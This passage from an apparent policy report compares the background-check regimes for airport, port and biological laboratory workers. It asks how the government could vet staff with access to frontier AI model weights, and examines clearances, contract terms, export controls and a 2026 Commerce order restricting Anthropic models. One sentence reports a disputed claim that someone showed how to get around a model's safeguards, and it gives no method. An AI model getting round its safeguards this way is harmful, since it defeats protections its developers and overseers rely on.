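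Black and Latino workers filed a large share of the challenges. Among almost 300 workers who contested criminal records, 54 percent of those seeking waivers were Black, compared with 14 percent of port workers nationally. Black workers also filed 41 percent of the appeals over criminal records, and Latino workers 29 percent. Drug offences accounted for more than half of these appeals and waivers. Latino workers waited longest for approval, at 243 days, compared with 200 for Black workers and 180 for white workers.

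These percentages describe the project's clients, who were not a random sample. Most were longshore workers, with fewer truck drivers. The national comparison left out small employers and many self-employed drivers, so it may understate how many port workers belonged to minority groups. The clients' average delay could be shorter or longer than the average for all challengers. Emsellem and colleagues noted that legal help may have sped up their clients' cases. But workers who were approved quickly had no reason to ask for help, and leaving them out would make the average delay look longer. The client files are good evidence that long delays happened and harmed workers, but weak evidence of how long a typical challenger waited.

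Congress responded to the delays in 2010 by requiring TSA to answer an initial application within 30 days. The same limit applies to appeals and waivers only "to the greatest extent practicable", which gives a worker little to rely on if TSA is late.

### Refusals at laboratories and airports

The Federal Select Agent Program refuses very few laboratory workers. In 2024 it refused 18 people and granted 4,210 approvals, or roughly one refusal for every 230 approvals. The approval count includes renewals and scientists who work at more than one site. The program refused 17 people in 2023 and 16 in 2022, when about 8,500 people had access.

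All 18 people refused in 2024 were restricted persons, and seven of them were in the United States unlawfully. So the program apparently refused no one that year because an agency suspected them of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, though it may have limited someone's access for that reason. A foreign-agent ground would probably catch few people, but it would give the government a lawful way to act in the rare case. The program's summary for 2024 does not report how many people won an appeal.

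There seems to be no official national count of refusals or reversals at airports, possibly because each airport or airline reviews the criminal records itself. A law that leaves decisions to employers should require them to report these totals, or Congress will not know how many people the law has kept out of work.

### The same conviction under each law

Suppose a court convicted a man of selling cocaine, a felony, in January 2016. In June 2026, he applies for an airport badge, a port card and access to select agents. He has no other criminal record and is a US citizen.

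| | He left prison in January 2018 | He left prison in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Passes the criminal check | Passes the criminal check |
| Port | Passes the criminal check | Disqualified until January 2028, but can ask for a waiver |
| Laboratory | Barred for life, with no waiver | Barred for life, with no waiver |

The airport disregards the conviction because it is more than ten years old, and the date he left prison doesn't matter. That date does count under the port law, so a longer sentence makes the port law stricter than the airport law for the same crime. If he had applied for the badge six months earlier, in December 2025, the airport would have had to reject him, and he could not have asked for a waiver. The date makes no difference at the laboratory.

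## Deadlines, fees and delays in starting the checks

Commercial airports had to start refusing unvetted applicants 17 days after President Bush signed the aviation act. Laboratories had to start barring unapproved staff 17 months after he signed the Bioterrorism Act. The first ports began enforcing the card requirement almost six years after the maritime act became law.

Federal agencies normally make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, gives the public time to respond, answers the main objections and issues a final rule. The process often takes more than a year. An agency can skip the proposal and public comment if it has good cause, such as an emergency, or if Congress exempts it. All three acts contained some exemption, so a missing exemption cannot explain why the ports took so long.

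### Airports

The FAA published its fingerprint rule on 6 December 2001 and put it into effect the same day, before taking public comments. It set a comment deadline of 7 January, then added ten days at the request of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group. The FAA later reopened the comment period, but by then airports were already applying the rule.

The FAA said it was moving quickly because terrorists might take airport jobs or recruit people who already had them. It also had recent evidence that the old employment check was unreliable. Over the previous year it had reviewed hundreds of employment investigations and found many in which a friend or relative had accounted for a gap of more than 12 months, which screening companies routinely accepted. In October 2001 an audit found current employees with disqualifying convictions. At least one of them appeared to have been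 properly investigated, but the investigation had found no reason to request an FBI check.

From 6 December 2001, every new applicant for unescorted access needed a fingerprint check, including those at smaller airports, where the 2000 act would not have required one until November 2003. Existing staff had until 6 December 2002. Prentice warned in *Fingerprints*, a trade article for aviation workers, that this deadline applied to flight crews and most mechanics as well as baggage screeners. The FAA handed its security work to TSA in February 2002, according to the Federal Register, but the deadline did not change.

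The U.S. Code let TSA phase in the checks of existing employees without normal rulemaking. This exemption did not cause the quick start, because the FAA had already drafted its rule under older powers. It would have mattered more if the agency had had no draft rule.

The airports moved quickly only on the criminal history check. The act also required a search of other agencies' records, but the FAA left that search for later rules.

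### Laboratories

The Bioterrorism Act required an interim final rule, which binds people while the agency is still taking comments and may revise it. Congress also set the effective date and the transition in the statute. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) appeared on 13 December 2002 and took effect on 7 February 2003, four days before comments closed. The department had published the most technical part, the list of agents, in August, so scientists had already been able to comment on it.

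Laboratories that already held select agents could keep working if they met a series of dates in 2003:

- **12 March:** apply to register, and send the Justice Department applications for the laboratory, its owners and its responsible official.
- **12 April:** have approval for those applicants, and have submitted applications for everyone else with access.
- **12 June:** have approval for everyone with access.
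- **12 September:** put a security plan into operation.
- **12 November:** hold a registration certificate and comply with the whole rule.

The Justice Department was not ready for this timetable. According to an FBI filing, the Attorney General gave the FBI the job on 30 January 2003, a week before the rule took effect, and the FBI's director chose a division to do the work on 25 March. The new group started processing applications on 14 April, when the first approvals were supposed to be complete. The deadline for individuals moved from June to November. CDC's *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)* told laboratories running training courses that participants needed only to have filed their forms and fingerprints before then.

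Laboratories were also late. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that the FBI had received only 1,108 applications by 11 April, compared with 9,720 by 12 November. About 41 percent of the 9,720 were incomplete, often lacking a form or legible fingerprints. The FBI sent thousands of letters requesting the missing material, and the number of pending applications reached about 5,800 in August.

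The FBI had staffed the group with 18 people borrowed from its background check system for gun buyers. On 31 October, 12 days before the deadline, it replaced them with nine permanent staff who still needed training. This cut capacity from about 1,200 assessments a month to 500.

The health department responded with a second emergency rule. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2003), published on 3 November, gave provisional access to anyone whose complete application reached the FBI by 12 November and who met the other requirements. This access lasted until the department made a final decision. CDC skipped notice and comment because it feared the deadline would disrupt the work of hundreds of laboratories and thousands of people.

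On 12 November the FBI still had 3,855 applications pending. The applicants fell into two groups:

- 2,947 had sent everything and could receive provisional access.
- 908 had not, and could no longer work with select agents.

The 908 seem to be the first large group of laboratory staff the law kept out for lack of a check. Keeping out only people who had not finished their forms was sensible, because those who had done their part did not suffer for the FBI's delay and the others had a strong reason to finish. But someone the FBI would later find ineligible could handle anthrax in the meantime. By June 2004 the FBI had cut the pending cases to 401, which it could process in its normal time.

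By the end of 2004 the FBI had finished processing 12,982 applications and had designated 72 people as restricted, most of them for felony convictions. One was an agent of a foreign power. Twenty people appealed, and six won.

### Ports

Bush signed the maritime act and the law creating the Department of Homeland Security on the same day, 25 November 2002. TSA and the Coast Guard, which shared responsibility for the port card, moved to the new department a few months later.

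The maritime act let the government issue temporary rules without notice and comment, but those rules expired after a year. The Coast Guard used this power in 2003 to require security plans for ports and ships. TSA could not have used it in the same way for the card, because the card wasn't ready. TSA originally planned to start issuing cards in August 2004 but was still testing a prototype in 2005.

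The Department of Homeland Security's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) Implementation in the Maritime Sector* (2007) reports that TSA and the Coast Guard proposed a rule on 22 May 2006, three and a half years after the act became law. They allowed 45 days for comments and held four public meetings, which about 1,200 people attended. Many people asked for more time to comment, but the department refused because it wanted to start as soon as possible. It received about 1,770 written comments and published the final rule on 25 January 2007.

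Most of the comments concerned card readers. The card was supposed to hold the worker's fingerprint data so that a reader at the gate could confirm his identity, but the department had not settled the technical specification. It therefore left the readers for a later rule and relied on spot checks by Coast Guard officers with handheld devices. Deferring the readers was probably what got the vetting started, since a guard can look at a card without one. It also left ports without much of the benefit of a biometric card for years. The Coast Guard did not issue its final rule on readers until 2016, and has since postponed parts of it.

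Enrolment opened in Wilmington, Delaware, in October 2007. Ports in New England began to turn away people without cards on 15 October 2008, and the requirement covered the whole country from 15 April 2009.

Port workers had faced a simpler federal check before that. In April 2006 the Coast Guard began requiring identification from people entering waterfront facilities, and the government checked their background information. The measure relied on the Magnuson Act, the 1950 law behind the old screening of seamen, and needed no new statute or card. The department called it a stopgap. It did not include the fingerprint check that Congress had ordered, but it suggests that the government could have started checking names against terrorism records much earlier.

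### How Congress repaired the port law

The Security and Accountability for Every Port Act, known as the SAFE Port Act, became law on 13 October 2006. It kept the 2002 design and added what the original law had lacked, starting with dates:

| Step | Deadline in the SAFE Port Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule on the card | 1 January 2007 | 25 January 2007 |
| Ten highest-priority ports | 1 July 2007 | Enrolment had not opened anywhere |
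| Next 40 ports | 1 January 2008 | Enrolment under way, no port enforcing |
| All other ports | 1 January 2009 | Nationwide enforcement from 15 April 2009 |

The act also required the government to run a pilot programme for card readers and to process merchant seamen's documents and port cards together. New employees could start work after an initial check, including a search of the terrorist watchlist, while the rest of the assessment continued. Someone who had already passed a similar federal check would not have to pay for another one.

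The deadlines helped somewhat. TSA and the Coast Guard had proposed their rule five months before the act passed, so the process was already under way, but the act probably made it harder to delay the rule for another year. The later deadlines had less effect because TSA still had to open enrolment centres and produce more than a million cards, and the act set no consequence for missing a date.

### Why the ports took longest

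Airports could start quickly because they already had badge offices, a list of disqualifying crimes and a way to send fingerprints to the FBI. The FAA only had to extend the check to more people. In 2000 Congress had written a fingerprint requirement that the FAA called "self-executing", so checks of new applicants at the largest airports began without a new rule. A self-executing requirement works only when the people who must obey it already know how to carry out the check.

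The laboratories had no such system, yet they finished within 17 months. They also had no single agency in charge. The health and agriculture departments made the decisions, and the FBI did the searches. Their main advantages were a compulsory interim rule with dates set in the statute, a much smaller workforce, and a check that ended in a letter instead of a new kind of card. The dates forced the agencies to act before they were ready, which caused the backlog but also exposed it within months.

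The port law had no working check to extend and, until 2006, no date for the card. Its managers had to design the technology and the vetting together. The technology looks like the larger obstacle, given how simply the Coast Guard introduced its name check in 2006, but TSA was evidently also slow to build a vetting programme when no new card was needed. In October 2001 Congress ordered checks on drivers who carry hazardous materials, and TSA did not start taking fingerprints from new applicants until January 2005, 39 months later.

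An AI law would resemble the laboratory law more than the port law if it covered a few thousand people at a few companies. The companies already have badges and computer accounts, so the government could tell them who may have access and let them enforce those decisions. A new federal card would add delay for little benefit. The law should also name the agency that runs the searches and give it money and staff before the first deadline. The Justice Department's late start in 2003 shows why the law should spell this out.

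### Who pays

Congress required airport employers to pay for the criminal record check. The government sets a reasonable fee and returns the money to the account that covered the cost. This rule predates the 2001 act and spares cleaners and baggage handlers from paying for a check when they may not get the job.

TSA charges for the port card under a different law. The homeland security appropriations act for 2004, in a provision now at 6 U.S.C. 469, requires the department to charge reasonable fees for credentials and background checks in transport. Total fees may not exceed the department's costs, and each fee must be reasonably related to the service. The department may spend the money only on that service, which includes deciding waivers and appeals, so workers with clean records help pay for the cases of those who challenge a refusal.

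The fee law does not specify whether the worker or the employer must pay. At ports, workers apply for the card themselves, so they pay the fee unless their employer or union agrees to cover it. The standard fee was $132.50 when enrolment opened, or $105.25 for someone who had already passed a comparable check. In recent years the standard fee has been about $125, and the card lasts five years.

The FBI does not appear to charge laboratories or scientists for the security risk assessment, so taxpayers pay most of the cost. Laboratories still cover the cost of the paperwork, and they or the applicant may have to pay someone to take the fingerprints.

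| | Months from signature to rule | Months from signature to enforcement | Federal cost per person | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports | Less than 1 | Less than 1 for applicants; 12.5 for existing staff | FBI fee, recently under $15, plus handling charges that vary by airport | Employer |
| Laboratories | 6 | 17 | Apparently no fee | Federal government |
| Ports | 50 | 71 at the first ports; 77 nationwide | About $125 for five years | Worker, unless someone reimburses him |

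The 2004 fee law applies only to transport, so an AI law would need its own authority to charge fees. Even a $125 fee would be trivial for a frontier developer, and making the employer pay it would avoid deterring applicants. Because fees arrive only once people enrol, Congress would still have to appropriate money to hire the first reviewers and build the system.

### Processing times and workload

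Airport badges have no national waiting time because each airport runs its own badge office. The FBI usually answers an electronic fingerprint search within a day or two, so most of the wait comes from paperwork, TSA's own checks and any record that someone has to review. TSA has advised port workers to apply at least 60 days before they need the card, which suggests they should not rely on the 30-day legal limit.

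At the end of 2004, the FBI normally finished laboratory assessments in 45 days or less. That figure is old, but the reasons for delay probably still apply. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that researching a single case could take two weeks to six months. Some state and local court records existed only on paper. If an applicant said he had been in a mental institution, the FBI had to find out whether he had gone voluntarily, and some institutions were reluctant to say. The FBI also had to wait for other offices to run immigration and terrorism searches.

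CDC gave three examples of good cause for a faster decision: a public health emergency, a research grant about to expire, and a short visit by a prominent scientist. It warned laboratories not to request faster decisions for routine hiring. AI companies compete hard for staff, so they would probably want faster decisions for ordinary recruits, and a law that offered them would need enough reviewers to deliver them.

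GAO found in 2011 that TSA was struggling to staff its reviews. TSA was running 17 vetting programmes that covered about 15 million transport workers. With constant staffing, each reviewer at its adjudication centre would have had to review about 30 files by hand every working day in the year to June 2011, but most reviewers were contractors and many left. GAO said this turnover had affected TSA's ability to keep up. It recommended a staffing plan that compared the costs and benefits of contractors and federal employees, and the department agreed.

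TSA also did not review some of the criminal records that states sent it on drivers who carried hazardous materials, because its case system could not capture them efficiently. Hiring more staff would not have solved this problem on its own.

Congress had asked GAO whether federal and local checks duplicated each other. Four of the six state licensing agencies that GAO examined ran their own criminal checks on these drivers. At ports, the extra requirements usually included a local identity card in addition to the federal one. Some of these programmes charged fees on top of TSA's. GAO nevertheless concluded that the local programmes complemented the federal ones. Port officials told GAO that their programmes had benefits that TSA's did not, though they had an obvious interest in defending them. Even where a local check serves its own purpose, any fee for it adds to what the worker pays.

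Federal agencies can reduce duplication by accepting each other's checks. The 2007 port rule let TSA decide whether another agency's assessment was comparable to its own. The laboratory law, the Bioterrorism Act, is stricter. In October 2003, with the deadline approaching, a senior Defense Department official asked the FBI to exempt 400 employees because they already held security clearances. The FBI refused because government lawyers had concluded that the Act didn't allow it.

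The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI routinely searched a database of foreign terrorists for laboratory applicants, but investigators did not search it for a Top Secret clearance. That is a practical reason to keep the extra check for applicants who already hold a clearance. Some AI lab employees hold clearances for government work, and their employers will probably ask for the same exemption. Congress could accept the clearance for the searches it already covers and require only the missing ones.

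## What the government can already do about AI lab staff without a new law

The government already has some power over who works with the most capable AI models. It can investigate a lab employee who needs classified information, write security conditions into defence contracts, and require a licence before a company releases controlled technology to a foreign employee. It has also offered to help companies vet their staff. None of these powers lets it vet a US citizen who handles model weights at a private lab and has no part in government work.

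### Security clearances

Security clearances let the government check a worker against more of its records than any other existing power does. The National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created by executive order in 1993, covers private companies that handle classified information. An employee who needs a clearance answers a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past jobs. Investigators check the answers against criminal, financial and intelligence records, and officials weigh the results under published guidelines. The checks continue after the government grants the clearance. A contractor's employee who is about to lose a clearance can usually ask for a hearing.

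The federal government probably already vets some AI lab staff. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* that the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Engineers who maintain those systems would normally need clearances. Their colleagues who train the next commercial model would not need them, even if they have access to far more valuable weights.

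A company cannot vet all its staff through security clearances. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company first, and the company may not request clearances just to build up a reserve of cleared staff. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, although a foreign expert with rare skills can sometimes get limited access to classified information. Even if an employee were refused a clearance, that would not bar them from accessing the company's own model weights.

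The President also could not easily classify the weights. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government. Weights that a company trains with its own money for its own customers fit none of these descriptions. A version that a lab builds for an intelligence agency could qualify, but only the people working on that version would then need clearances.

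### Security terms in defence contracts

Contracts can impose security duties on unclassified work. The most relevant provision is section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation law, enacted on 18 December 2025. It requires the Defense Secretary to develop a security framework for the department's AI and machine-learning technologies, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

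The law firm Crowell explains in *CMMC for AI?* that the new security requirements will apply to companies with Pentagon contracts or agreements to develop, deploy, store or host the AI that the section covers. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of these requirements against the harm of slowing AI down. It will then put the requirements into its procurement regulations, which contractors have to follow.

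Congress set no deadline for the framework or the requirements. It told the Pentagon to plan a timetable and report on its progress by 16 June 2026. It is unclear how much progress the Pentagon has made since then, and a progress report does not bind contractors. Crowell compares the section to the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which began with a provision in the 2020 defence law and took years to finalise.

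These terms could require a lab to screen its staff and limit access to weights, but giving the lab FBI records would still require a statute. A contractor can check some things without government files. For example, GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis for government suppliers, advised companies to verify the citizenship of everyone working on Pentagon cloud contracts.

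The larger weakness is that a contract binds only companies that have one, so the Pentagon cannot use contract terms to protect the weights of a developer it refuses to deal with. Anthropic was not among the seven companies with classified-network agreements, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later boasted of having "kicked" the company out of the building.

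### The Defense Production Act

In September 1950, a month after the Magnuson Act, Congress passed the Defense Production Act. It lets the President collect information about industries that matter to national defence and require companies to fill government orders before other business. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI used the Act to require companies that trained the most powerful models to report who possessed the weights and how the companies protected them. President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025.

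A president could probably use the act to ask frontier developers how they vet their staff. It would be much harder to justify using it to vet the staff himself, because the act does not mention background checks on workers or give employers access to FBI files. The government lost *Schneider v. Smith* under the Magnuson Act, which at least dealt with sabotage, and it would have a weaker case under a law about industrial production. Most of that law's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent vetting programme.

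### Export controls and deemed exports

Export law can apply to employees of a private lab that has no government contract. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls civilian technology with military uses. Its regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If model weights are controlled, a French engineer opening the file in San Francisco legally counts as an export to France.

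US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules, but the company may need a licence for everyone else. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up somewhere it shouldn't. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

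Licensing comes close to individual federal vetting because officials decide whether a named person may have access, and they can consult intelligence agencies about the applicant. But the officials are judging a proposed export, and the law does not require fingerprints or a search of FBI records. The company receives a decision, sometimes with conditions, but has no general right to know what is in the government's files.

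Companies in other industries manage this through technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and how the company will secure it. BIS expects such a plan to include personnel screening. Just Security recommends the same approach for AI labs, with more vetting for more sensitive access. Most foreign staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government blacklists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face something close to a clearance investigation.

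The Biden administration put some model weights on the export control list in January 2025, but sources differ on the rule's current status. Rozenshtein states that the Trump administration rescinded it, as does Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes it only as unenforced, as did the analyst Chris McGuire in an interview with ChinaTalk. On either account, labs do not in practice need licences under that rule before foreign researchers handle weights. Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and it did so in June 2026.

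### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order took effect immediately because it was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to require a particular company to get a licence without first making a rule.

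According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The letter arose from a dispute over Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get around the safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

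Neither side's explanation involved a disloyal employee. The order nevertheless covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because it included deemed exports.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Just Security reports that the company's own foreign-person employees lost access too. Anthropic therefore lost the help of some people who might have repaired the safeguards, a danger Rozenshtein pointed out three days after the letter.

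The government then retreated in stages:

- **15 June:** Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington.
- **18 June:** a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo told Lutnick that his action appeared to be a significant new use of export law.
- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to block the order.
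- **26 June:** Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees.
- **30 June:** he withdrew the remaining controls on both models.

The exemption of 26 June, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), covered "Anthropic's foreign national employees" as a group, without requiring a check of each person. Lutnick justified it by citing the safeguards now in place and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and future releases. These employees had to wait until 30 June for Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put the standoff at 18 days. Lutnick's public announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export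 restrictions*, expressly included deemed exports.

### Where export law stops

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might go to a military intelligence user in certain countries. Mayer Brown noted that nobody had used the second power to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

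Lawyers were most doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review found this argument unpersuasive because the deemed export rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

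This objection does not apply to an employee who handles the weights directly, because he receives the actual technology, as both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review accept. So the government's legal position is stronger against a lab's foreign staff than against its customers, even though customers were the main concern in June. The government would still have to show that the weights meet the definition of controlled technology. That definition covers information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick's letter did not identify such an item.

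Even if its legal basis is firm, a deemed-export rule is a bad substitute for vetting. An American needs no government approval before he gets access to model weights, although he commits a crime if he sells them to a foreign intelligence service and exports them without a required licence. A Canadian with an excellent record might need a licence on his first day. The rule could also stop applying to a researcher on the day he becomes a permanent resident, even though his loyalties and his family abroad have not changed.

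A deemed-export rule could still affect many people. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The rule would cover a much smaller share, because many of these researchers must be citizens or permanent residents by now, and some are Americans who studied abroad. The labs do not publish their own figures.

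An employee shut out by an export order has few ways to respond. The company, not the employee, applies for the licence and negotiates with the government. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the general law on challenging federal agencies in court. Legion LegalTech's suit tried to get around this exemption by arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. An employee would probably have to argue something similar.

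The separate export rules on military technology use a better test than nationality, because what a person does is a stronger guide to risk than his passport. They let some foreign companies and organisations share the technology with staff of other nationalities after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, business ties and continuing contact with government agents. But the employer does the screening, and it has no access to the intelligence files that might reveal contacts an employee wants to hide.

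The June order worked quickly in large part because Commerce restricted access by nationality, which did not require this kind of individual inquiry. Anthropic cut off access within hours, while the airports took a year to fingerprint their existing workers.

### The order and the memorandum on voluntary cooperation

Trump had signed two documents on frontier AI shortly before the letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them.

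Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for language of this kind. Opponents of staff vetting may quote the clause, but it covers the development and release of models and doesn't mention the people who work on them. It also limits only what section 3 authorises, so Commerce was still free to use export law ten days later.

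The Information, as cited by Just Security, reported that some officials had suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the order. The final order mentions insider risk once, where it allows for protections against it when a company gives the government access to a model. These protections seem aimed mainly at leaks from the government's side.

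The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on 5 June and does cover vetting. Section 4(c) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary), the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence on threats, testing a company's defences and "assisting with personnel vetting".

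Under the memorandum, a company can decline to take part, and an agency can set up a partnership that includes no vetting. The memorandum does not specify which employees the agencies would check, which records they would search, or what would happen after a bad result. It also requires agencies to act within existing law and creates no enforceable rights, so it cannot loosen the rules on FBI records or give an employee a right to appeal.

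The choice of agencies also matters, because the FBI holds the national criminal records and leads counter-intelligence work inside the United States. The memorandum addresses the FBI's director, among others, but section 4(c) gives the bureau no task. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and must follow strict rules on how it handles information about Americans. It might know that a foreign service is interested in a lab, but it is not set up to run background checks on the lab's staff.

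Federal help could still solve a problem for companies in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. An employer there that buys an investigative report on applicants must tell them the nature of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counter-intelligence assessments of themselves. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

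That would protect the government's sources, but the applicant could lose a job because of a secret recommendation that he cannot contest or may not know about. The government could argue that the company made the decision, but that argument would look weak if every lab followed every recommendation. *Greene v. McElroy* also requires explicit authority for secret evidence, and a line about "assisting" is unlikely to provide it.

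### Vetting help since June 2026

The 120 days ran out on 3 October, and there is little public evidence of what the agencies have done about vetting. In August the NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If the agency is that discreet about testing, it could well be helping a lab check applicants without announcing it.

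The public agreements of the autumn were about models. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September as four layers of controls and audits to make sure that models act as intended. Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose other leaders include the head of the Office of Personnel Management. Those two officials set most of the government's own vetting rules, so the task force would be a natural place to design a vetting scheme for the labs, although its announced duties are much more general.

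Meanwhile, the labs have been hiring people with intelligence and security experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from late November. According to the report, OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic had hired from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff, and told the newspaper that it ran strict personnel vetting.

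Former officials bring experience, but they cannot lawfully search their old agencies' files for a new employer. This limits how well a lab can guard against the threats Anthropic described in the filing for its stock market listing. The company wrote that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they joined. A private investigator can catch a careless impostor but is much less likely to find out that an intelligence service has approached a genuine employee's family.

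### Existing powers against what a vetting law needs

The table compares these powers with the ten provisions a vetting statute needs. A "yes" in the clearances column applies only to classified work, so clearances provide none of the ten for a lab's ordinary weights. The contract column assumes that the Pentagon eventually writes staff screening into its rules under section 1513.

| Provision | Clearances | Defence contract terms | Export controls | Defense Production Act | Voluntary help |
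|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of who needs approval | Yes | Partly: staff on covered contracts | Partly: foreign persons only | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Duty to submit names and fingerprints | Yes | Partly: a contract could require names | Partly: licence applications, no fingerprints | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Authority for the FBI check | Yes | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Order to search other records | Yes | **Gap** | **Gap:** officials may consult files but need not | **Gap** | **Gap:** agencies may offer |
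| Authority to keep checking | Yes | **Gap:** company monitoring only | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Named official and grounds for decision | Yes | **Gap:** company decides | Partly: Commerce judges diversion risk | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Ban on access without approval | Yes | Partly: while the contract lasts | Partly: foreign persons, controlled technology | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Procedure for people refused | Yes | **Gap** | **Gap:** company is the applicant | **Gap** | **Gap** |
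| Limits on use and disclosure | Yes | Depends on the contract | Partly: licence information | Partly: company information | **Gap** |
| Regulations, fees and state checks | Partly: rules, no fees | Partly: rules, no fees | Partly: rules, no fees | Partly: rules on production and reporting | **Gap** |

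## Political conditions for an AI vetting law

Existing powers leave most lab staff unvetted, so a compulsory check would need an act of Congress. The three acts of 2001 and 2002 all followed a national shock, but many shocks lead to no law, and even after September 11, Congress took years to extend vetting to some other industries.

### Why some disasters produce laws

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the federal government takes up some subjects and ignores others. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and public opinion. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, so people who already have a proposal do better than people who only then start writing one.

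Thomas Birkland applied this idea to disasters. He calls a disaster a focusing event if it is sudden, rare and harmful, and if officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. In *The World Changed Today* (2004), he concluded that September 11 opened the window largely for existing ideas, with some innovation in cockpit security. The check on airport workers fits this account well because a presidential commission had recommended it in 1990.

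In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland compared aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes, and argued that awareness leads to policy only under certain conditions. These include media coverage, a large public that feels affected, groups that campaign on the issue, and ideas that lawmakers can draw on. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, adds that focusing events work differently in different policy fields, which is a good reason to look at fields other than aviation security.

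### Chemical plants and railways

Many chemical plants store gases that could kill people in nearby towns if a saboteur released them. Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill on chemical plant security in October 2001, and a Senate committee approved it 19 to 0 in July 2002. Chemical and oil companies then lobbied hard against it, mainly because it would have pressed them to switch to safer chemicals and processes. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

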